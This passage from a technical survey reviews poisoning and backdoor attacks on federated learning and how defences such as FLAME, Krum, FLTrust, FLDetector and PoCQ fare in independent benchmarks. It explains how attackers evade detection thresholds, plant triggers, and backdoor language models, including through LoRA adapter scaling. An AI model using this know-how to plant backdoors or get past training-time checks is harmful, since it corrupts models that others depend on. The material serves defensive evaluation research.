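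In these 2021 experiments, a suitable limit stopped every attack confined to a single round. Attackers who took part in every round did better, though how much better depended on their target. Their attempts to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones succeeded less than 10% of the time. With European-style sevens, which are rare in the data, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attack that relabelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach 50%. Honest participants have few of these rare images, so their updates do little to correct the error. Attacks that added an artificial trigger to ordinary images worked like attacks on rare ones.

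### Participants as verifiers

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows any check that the server can publish as a formula of additions and multiplications. Participants verify one another's proofs using secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until someone combines enough of them.

Suppose A's secret is 10. A chooses a random slope, say 3, and gives three verifiers the values of 10 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 16 and 19. Any two of these points determine the line and its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret, but one point doesn't. If D shares the secret 2 with a slope of −1, the verifiers receive 1, 0 and −1. Each verifier adds its two values, giving 14, 16 and 18. These lie on a line that equals 12 at *x* = 0, so the server can recover the sum of the secrets without seeing either one.

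EIFFeL uses curves instead of lines so *m* malicious participants can't pool their pieces to recover a secret. The server can correct false pieces from *m* verifiers if *m* is less than a third of the total number of verifiers. The server removes updates that fail the check and continues with the rest. In RoFL, by contrast, a participant who sends inconsistent masks can force the server to abandon the round.

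A published formula can check an update's length or its cosine similarity to a reference that everyone knows, such as the server's own update. It can't use other participants' private updates, which Krum would need. With 100 participants, 10% of them poisoning, a digit classifier reached the same accuracy as it would without an attack, in 2.4 seconds per round.

Because the check is public, attackers can test an update against it before sending the update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also guarantee that every honest update will count, but only by assuming that honest updates pass the check. They reason that a participant whose update fails can see this in advance and has no incentive to take part. If the reference came from a general hospital, the children's clinic could therefore decide not to take part.

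### Similarities between hidden updates

Comparing participants with each other requires computation on several hidden updates at once. Lesaignoux and colleagues list systems that do this. BREA and ByzSecAgg select updates in the manner of Multi-Krum using multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result while keeping their inputs secret from each other. PRFL applies this technique to FLTrust, and ShieldFL computes cosine similarity on encrypted updates. SEAR relies on trusted hardware, as CrowdGuard does.

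If such a system shows the server only the distance between each pair of participants' updates, the server can calculate Krum scores exactly. The distances also reveal whose data are unlike everyone else's, which may be sensitive.

For 100 participants and 1.3 million weights, comparing every pair takes about 6.5 billion multiplications on hidden values per round, while comparing everyone with a single reference takes 131 million. Sorting and thresholds require further computation. The computer has to process every digit when it compares two hidden numbers, because stopping at the first digit that differs, as it normally could, would reveal something about the numbers.

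### Testing overlapping groups

A server can also run ordinary secure aggregation on several overlapping groups and test each group's combined model. *FedGT* (2023) adapts this approach from group testing, which laboratories use to find infected blood samples without testing each one separately.

Suppose there are seven participants and three groups:

- Group 1 contains participants 1, 3, 5 and 7.
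- Group 2 contains participants 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Group 3 contains participants 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If there is one attacker and every test is accurate, the server can identify the attacker from which groups fail. For example, if groups 1 and 3 fail but group 2 passes, the attacker is participant 5, the only participant in groups 1 and 3 but not in group 2. The server never sees an individual update, but the participants lose some privacy because the server can subtract a group's sum from the sum of all seven to get the sum of just three updates.

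The method can also identify the wrong participant as the attacker. If participants 1 and 2 are both attackers, groups 1 and 2 fail, which points to participant 3. More groups would help, but they require more uploads and reveal more sums. The method can also misidentify a clinic as the attacker if the clinic's unusual data lower the accuracy of each group it joins. Like other accuracy tests, the group tests can miss backdoors.

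### Noise added for privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one participant's data, usually by clipping the updates and adding random noise. Noise that the server adds after combining the updates doesn't change the reliability signals in individual updates, but noise that participants add before uploading can hide those signals completely.

Suppose the noise in each weight has a standard deviation equal to the maximum length of an update. With 1,310,922 weights, the noise is about 1,145 times as long as the update. Two identical updates with independent noise have an expected cosine of less than one in a million, while unrelated vectors with this many entries have cosines of about 0.0009 by chance. Even if 100 participants split the job of adding noise, so that each adds only a tenth as much, the similarity is still far too small to detect.

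Noise can still weaken an attack that the server can't detect. Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to make rare examples harder to memorise, which would also make backdoors harder to plant. But the model would then learn less from honest participants' rare examples.

### A server that misreports its results

Secure aggregation doesn't show participants whether the server combined their updates correctly. A server could leave out one hospital's update and claim that the update had failed a check. The method of Lesaignoux and colleagues addresses this problem, but its server sees every update in full.

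Participants publish commitments to their updates on a public record that nobody can alter. The server then publishes proofs that it correctly calculated the cosines, applied the threshold and averaged the accepted updates. Anyone can check these proofs against the complete list of commitments, so the server can't omit or replace an update without being noticed.

The proofs hide which participants the server excluded, and how many, even from the participants themselves. This deprives adaptive attackers of useful feedback. But the children's clinic could also fail the cosine test in every round without finding out, even though the proofs correctly confirmed that the server had followed the rule.

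In the prototype, creating and checking the proofs took minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. Lesaignoux and colleagues also estimated how long both steps would take in larger federations.

| Weights | Participants | Creating the proofs | Checking the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

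The 147-second figure may be too low. In the prototype, the time for the two main proofs grew in proportion to the number of weights, but here ten times as many weights increase the time by only 36%.

The tests covered six attacks, none of which planted a backdoor, on three datasets, with 10% to 40% of participants malicious. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points with the filter, 2.8 with the coordinate-wise median, and 1.8 with FLAegis, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. FLAegis is impractical to prove. Restricting the filter to operations that are easy to prove lowered accuracy only slightly by comparison, but the filter was barely better than the median.

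The paper also reports a detection accuracy of 1.0 on FEMNIST when attackers copied an honest participant. That figure can't be exactly right if the copies were identical to the original, because the filter would have to treat them all the same way. Either the copies differed or the figure is rounded.

### Evidence that other participants can recompute

Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, do without a central server, so participants have to judge one another. A dishonest validator (a participant who checks others) could then vote against good updates. PoCQ makes validators publish the measurements behind their votes:

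1. Each participant publishes a hash of its update, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the update does. It also publishes the length of the change in each layer.
2. It then sends the full update to between four and six validators, whom a public rule assigns.
3. Each validator compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the four layers have a length below 0.1 or above 2.5 times the median, or if the cosine with the median direction is below −0.1.
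4. It publishes its vote with the length ratios and the cosine.

Anyone can recompute the ratios from the published lengths. Checking the cosine requires the updates themselves, so a rejected participant can challenge it. The validator must then disclose the updates it used, which can expose other participants' updates. Only a rejected participant can challenge a vote, so challenges do not guard against a validator who reports a falsely high cosine for an accomplice.

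The thresholds are loose. If a validator held all the updates in the two-weight example and treated the model as one layer, it would reject M but accept both D and N. The same pattern appeared in tests where 20 participants, four of them malicious, trained on images of colon tissue with moderately uneven data.

| Attack | Malicious updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy with plain averaging |
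|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.0% | 0.3% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Reversed signs | 91.0% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| Attack by Fang and colleagues | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 0.7% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

PoCQ caught most crude updates but hardly any of those designed to look normal. The *A Little Is Enough* updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the reference direction, compared with 0.23 for honest ones. These attacks did little damage with four attackers, but Abed and colleagues expect more damage if attackers make up a larger share of participants. They also argue that real attackers couldn't see the honest updates that the simulated attackers used. This is only partly reassuring, since the attackers in Baruch and colleagues' tests didn't need to see them.

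Validators who voted against everyone were easy to catch because their votes contradicted their own published measurements. PoCQ removed all of them, whether there were three, six or nine, without removing any honest participants. These experiments didn't test the challenge procedure, which is needed when a validator also falsifies the cosine.

When six such validators joined four participants using the attack by Fang and colleagues, PoCQ removed the six but also suspended four honest participants. The four remaining attackers then made up 40% of the active participants, and accuracy fell to 67.7%. Against sign reversal, PoCQ still worked when eight of the 20 participants were malicious, but when ten were, it rejected 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%.

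Checking took a validator 125 milliseconds per round, compared with 1,530 milliseconds for an older method in which validators retrain each model. The whole protocol made each round about 8% longer. The published hashes also expose free riders who resubmit an old update or exactly copy another participant's. But a small alteration changes the hash, and PoCQ caught none of the four free riders who slightly altered a copied update.

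## How the evidence performs in independent tests

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods against attacks and settings they chose. Independent testers have less reason to favour a method, although they may configure it badly. Their tests contradict many of the original claims, and sometimes one another.

### The FLPoison benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FLPoison and tested every combination of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training procedures and two ways of dividing the data, for 2,040 settings in total. Eight of the attacks edit updates to lower overall accuracy. The other seven plant backdoors or relabel images. Participants uploaded after every training step in one training procedure and after several steps in the other. All participants took part in every round.

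The table shows averages over both training procedures and both ways of dividing the data.

| Defence | Main evidence | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, targeted attacks, MNIST | Attack success, targeted attacks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | length | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
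| Multi-Krum | distance | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | each weight separately | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| DnC | direction of greatest disagreement | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| SignGuard | shares of signs | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| FLAME | direction, compared with other participants | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | direction, compared with the server's own update | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

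FLTrust has the best result in the first three columns, but under targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 the model still gave the attacker's output for nearly half of the test inputs. This agrees with Che and colleagues' finding that an update can point mostly in the right direction and still carry a targeted attack. Multi-Krum was the best defence against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but against untargeted attacks on MNIST it did worse than no defence. Six of the 17 defences, including Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, did worse than plain averaging in that column.

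Norm clipping, one of the simplest defences, kept more accuracy on MNIST under untargeted attacks than any defence except DnC and FLTrust, but it gave almost no protection against backdoors. DeepSight, which combines output-layer changes with the model's behaviour on random inputs, averaged 66.3% accuracy in the same MNIST tests, compared with 72.5% for median aggregation. DeepSight also took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, partly because the server ran each model on up to 20,000 random inputs, while median aggregation and the Krum family took 15 to 53 times as long.

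How much longer a defense takes than averaging depends heavily on the code. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as averaging in FLPoison, but less than twice as long in BackFed, a later benchmark described below.

FLPoison evaluates the finished model. It doesn't report how many attackers each defence caught or how many honest participants it excluded, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the signal identified any attackers.

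### What uneven data changed

All 17 defences lost accuracy under untargeted attacks when the data were uneven, but by very different amounts. On MNIST with an upload after every step, four of them were close in accuracy when participants had similar data. FLTrust averaged 95.4%, DnC 95.1%, FLAME 94.4% and the median 91.9%. With moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), FLTrust kept 88.3%, while DnC fell to 66.1%, FLAME to 55.0% and the median to 52.3%.

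Uneven data most helped the attacks that limit their distance from honest updates. Averaged over all defences in that setting, accuracy under one such attack, Min-Max, fell from 87.2% with similar data to 27.6% with uneven data. Without an attack, it fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. The uneven data spread the honest updates out, which gave Min-Max a much looser limit.

Against targeted attacks, Krum had a different drawback, a large loss of accuracy when participants' data was uneven. On CIFAR-10 with an upload after every step, its main-task accuracy fell from 72.6% with similar data to 44.6% with uneven data, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 8.2% to 9.4%. Norm clipping kept 74.7% accuracy on the uneven data, but the attack succeeded 52.6% of the time. Krum uses only one participant's update per round, which excludes most poisoned updates but also most honest ones.

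Independent tests can also make attacks look weaker than they are. On CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences and settings, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%, while sending random noise lowered it to 50.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the published formula for the size of the shift gave values too small for this dataset, and that an attacker would have to tune them by hand. Withstanding the untuned attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works.

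In another comparison, Krum's accuracy on MNIST under untargeted attacks fell by about 35 points when the share of attackers rose from 10% to 48%, while FLTrust and DnC lost about one point. But at 48%, 24 of the 50 participants were attackers, one more than Krum's guarantee covers.

### How papers on defences choose their tests

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six common weaknesses in how those papers test them. It then repeated some experiments with better setups on the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates.

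| Choice in the original tests | Share of the 50 papers | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the dataset | about 30% | The trimmed mean lost at most two points under attack on MNIST, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data for all participants | about 50% | On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| A slow training algorithm | about 40% | With a faster one, accuracy under attack on MNIST was 96% instead of 81% |
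| No test on a very large federation | 76% | With few attackers in a large federation, even plain averaging lost no accuracy |
| Simple attacks | about 40% | FLDetector went from perfect detection on MNIST to missing every attacker |
| No results for individual participants | 96% | Most participants' accuracy under attack was below the global figure |

Two of the six choices that Khan and colleagues present as sources of a false sense of security instead make an attack look more dangerous than it might be in practice. A slow algorithm gives attackers more rounds in which to do damage, and a small federation makes it easy to assume that attackers are a large share of the participants.

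How researchers divide the data matters as much as whether they divide it unevenly. One common method, introduced by Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong, sorts participants into groups, each with a surplus of one class. Khan and colleagues found that participants within a group then have nearly identical data, and that all participants have about the same number of examples. Under attack, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy with the most uneven division of this kind, compared with 59% for a Dirichlet division. Because honest participants in these groups always have close neighbours, such tests leave out the participants a distance check is most likely to misjudge, those with no close neighbours, such as the children's clinic in the earlier example.

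Total accuracy can also understate the damage from an attack. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in every class but one and trained a model with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, the model classified 68% of test images correctly, but its average accuracy per class was only 52% because the large class dominated the total. The attack reduced total accuracy to 48%, a smaller drop than the same attack caused on balanced data, where accuracy fell from 71% to 43%. But it nearly halved the average accuracy per class, to 27%.

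### FLDetector against attackers who know its prediction

The results for FLDetector are the clearest example of a signal that fails once attackers know about it. Honest updates also differ from the server's predictions, so the method cannot detect a harmful update that differs no more than an honest one would. Khan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the prediction and kept their updates within that normal range of difference.

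| 20% of participants malicious | Honest participants flagged, slow algorithm | Attackers missed, slow algorithm | Honest participants flagged, fast algorithm | Attackers missed, fast algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST with the slow algorithm, every participant that FLDetector flagged was honest. Across all 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and share of attackers, it missed every attacker in 20 and caught all of them in two. The problem persisted when the share of attackers was lowered to 5%.

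FEMNIST was difficult even without this knowledge. Against an older attack, with slight noise added to the images or labels, FLDetector made no mistakes on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but missed every attacker on FEMNIST. This contradicts its developers' report of accurate detection on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to the dataset's natural variety, which spreads honest updates further apart.

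The paper's tests are not completely disinterested, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who co-wrote it, also designed one of the strong attacks it recommends. The evidence against FLDetector consists of error rates that anyone can try to reproduce, so it doesn't depend on that recommendation.

### Errors that make attacks look stronger

Papers on attacks have flaws of their own. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, examined the published code of several backdoor attacks before building a benchmark to compare them:

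- Most of the programs added the trigger after preprocessing the image. A real attacker has to put it in the original image.
- The code for an attack called A3FL allowed pixel values outside the possible range. Correcting this weakened the attack considerably.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade defences, contained a faulty version of DeepSight, which made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates.
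- The tests of an attack called Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to measure its success.

According to the abstract of the version accepted for the ICLR 2026 conference, also titled *BackFed*, such bugs artificially inflate the attacks' reported performance. The abstract also states that most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could stop them by enforcing an upload deadline.

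Assumptions about who takes part in each round can have the same effect. In one distributed attack, each attacker plants a fragment of the trigger, and the original tests had all the attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues drew participants at random, the distributed attack was much weaker than an ordinary one with the same number of trigger pixels. On CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the ordinary attack.

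Attack success is also hard to interpret as a measure of a defence when attackers optimise the trigger against the current global model. The strongest of these attacks, IBA, succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything, because the trigger exploited a weakness left by honest training. Measuring the updates cannot detect this part of the attack, since no poisoned update caused it. After poisoning, IBA reached 100% under plain averaging, Krum, FLAME and nearly every other defence tested. Part of that success is due to the weakness in the honestly trained model, and a test can separate it from the effect of poisoning only by reporting how well the trigger works when no attacker takes part.

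### Detection in rounds with and without attackers

Dao and colleagues also counted detections, which FLPoison did not. In their CIFAR-10 tests, ten of 100 participants were malicious, the server drew ten participants per round, and the attack began after the model had finished its normal training. For rounds with at least one attacker, they measured precision, the share of flagged updates that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that the server flagged. The last column gives the share of honest participants flagged in rounds without attackers.

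| Defence | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST | Recall, FEMNIST | Honest participants flagged when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 69.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 93.7% | 25.6% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83.0% | 83.0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% | 99.1% |
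| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 5% |

These figures are for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Each round draws ten of the 100 participants, and about a third of rounds include no attacker. The other rounds include 1.5 attackers on average, so flagging updates at random in those rounds would give a baseline precision of about 15%.

FLAME and DeepSight did worse than that on CIFAR-10. FLAME flagged about 47% of the honest updates and 11.5% of the malicious ones, by a rough calculation from its precision and recall. The backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time under FLAME, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging, because excluding honest participants gave the attackers more influence.

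BackdoorIndicator's recall of 66.6% is also less useful than it seems, because the same calculation shows that the method flagged about nine of every ten updates. When there was no attack, it flagged almost every participant. Each participant in these tests had at most 500 examples, which may have been too few for honest training to erase the task that the server plants in the model.

FLDetector's figures on CIFAR-10 were identical for all five attacks that Dao and colleagues tried, so the method was probably responding to something other than the poison, such as which participants happened to return. On FEMNIST its precision was 10.6%, about what random flagging would give. The test was also unsuitable for FLDetector, which needs each participant's recent updates, because the server drew only a tenth of the participants per round.

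Multi-Krum had the best results on CIFAR-10, but the server gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. Its score in the last column is 0% because it excluded nobody when that number was zero. Even with this information, Multi-Krum caught only about a quarter of the attackers on FEMNIST, while DeepSight, which had failed on CIFAR-10, caught nearly all of them.

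The type of attack can also reverse the ranking of defenses. Krum limited the fixed-trigger backdoor's success rate to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 when attackers took part whenever the server drew them. When they all enlarged their updates and attacked in a single round, the success rate was 75.8% under Krum and zero under norm clipping. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's result to the enlarged updates lying close to each other, because Krum selects updates that are close to others.

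FLAME was among the best defences against backdoors in FLPoison and among the worst here, although both groups poisoned 20 images in every batch of 64. Unlike the test here, FLPoison had every participant take part in every round and had attackers present from the start of training. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested them separately. Krauß and Dmitrienko had also found FLAME worse than averaging.

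### How many attackers to expect

Khan and colleagues kept the usual 20% of malicious participants in most of their tests, but they question whether so many are plausible in a large federation. They trained a next-word prediction model on data from the programming site Stack Overflow, with 342,477 users as participants. An attacker would have to control more than 60,000 devices to reach 20%. At that share, the attack did serious damage even though the server drew only 50 participants per round. They report in one place that plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 5% of participants were malicious, and in another that it was unaffected below 2%.

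*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argued, in Khan and colleagues' summary, that compromising many devices costs too much to be practical, and that simple defences that use few resources make federated learning highly robust against the attackers who remain. It still found that when 0.01% of participants were malicious, they did some damage under plain averaging on three smaller tasks. Zhang and colleagues object that the paper considered only small numbers of attackers, which leaves the effect of larger groups unclear.

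The disagreement is partly about different kinds of federation. One compromised hospital among ten makes up 10% of the participants, but reaching that share in a large network of phones would require compromising thousands of them. *BackFed* is meant to be realistic, yet it uses 10% attackers throughout, which is a strong assumption for phones. In its dataset of Twitter messages, that means about 66,000 of 660,120 users.

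The Stack Overflow result also covers only attacks on main-task accuracy. With 50 participants per round and 1% of all participants malicious, about 60% of rounds contain no attacker, so honest updates have time to repair the damage. Tests by Lycklama and colleagues showed that honest updates are less effective at repairing a backdoor that works only on rare inputs. A share of attackers too small to harm main-task accuracy may therefore be enough for a backdoor.

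Detection is also harder to justify when there are few attackers. Most rounds then contain only honest participants, and nearly all flags are false even with a fairly accurate detector, as the base-rate calculation showed. In such a federation, FLAME would normally flag 39.3% of honest participants, its rate in attack-free rounds.

### Language models

Almost all of these results come from image classifiers. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, none of the commonly used datasets consisted of text. Dao and colleagues attacked two small language models, one predicting the next word in Reddit comments and the other judging whether a tweet is positive. Attackers enlarged their updates to replace the global model, and the backdoor succeeded more than 95% of the time. It still did so 200 rounds after the attack ended, and performance on ordinary text hardly changed.

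Large language models add a complication because participants who fine-tune one together often upload only adapters, small matrices that modify a model whose original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the most common method, the change to a weight matrix is the product *BA* of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and adapters of rank 8, a participant uploads 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

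The signals then depend on whether the server measures the uploaded matrices or their product. Doubling every entry of *B* and halving every entry of *A* leaves the product, and therefore the model, unchanged, but it changes the matrices' norms and their distances from other participants' matrices. A server can avoid this by measuring the product, but it must then handle the full-sized matrix again. Thresholds tuned on image networks with a million weights are unlikely to work for either measurement.

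### What a convincing test would report

A test should report the false-positive rate for each honest participant, because an average doesn't show who is affected. An average of 5% could mean that the server flags each honest participant in one round out of 20, or that it flags the same five out of 100 in every round. The test should also include honest participants whose data differ from everyone else's in a known way, such as the children's clinic.

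The number of honest participants limits what a test can show about false alarms. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest upload in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent honest uploads with no false alarms. Twenty participants over 150 rounds would produce 3,000 uploads, but they would come from only 20 sets of data. If none of those sets is unusual, testers learn little about how the detector would treat a clinic with unusual data that joins later.

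The attackers should know the signal and its threshold, and the tester should tune their attacks to the dataset. The test should also include crude attacks, since random noise did more damage in FLPoison than several subtle attacks. The tester should compare attack success under the defence with attack success under plain averaging, which several defences failed to beat, and under an average of only the honest updates, which shows what perfect detection would have achieved.

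Tests should vary the share of attackers from the usual 20% down to a level that suits the federation, without giving the server that figure. One complete run should contain no attackers, because a server has to keep its defence on even when nobody attacks. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without any attack, plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, norm clipping 73.3%, the coordinate-wise median 54.1% and FoolsGold 10.2%.
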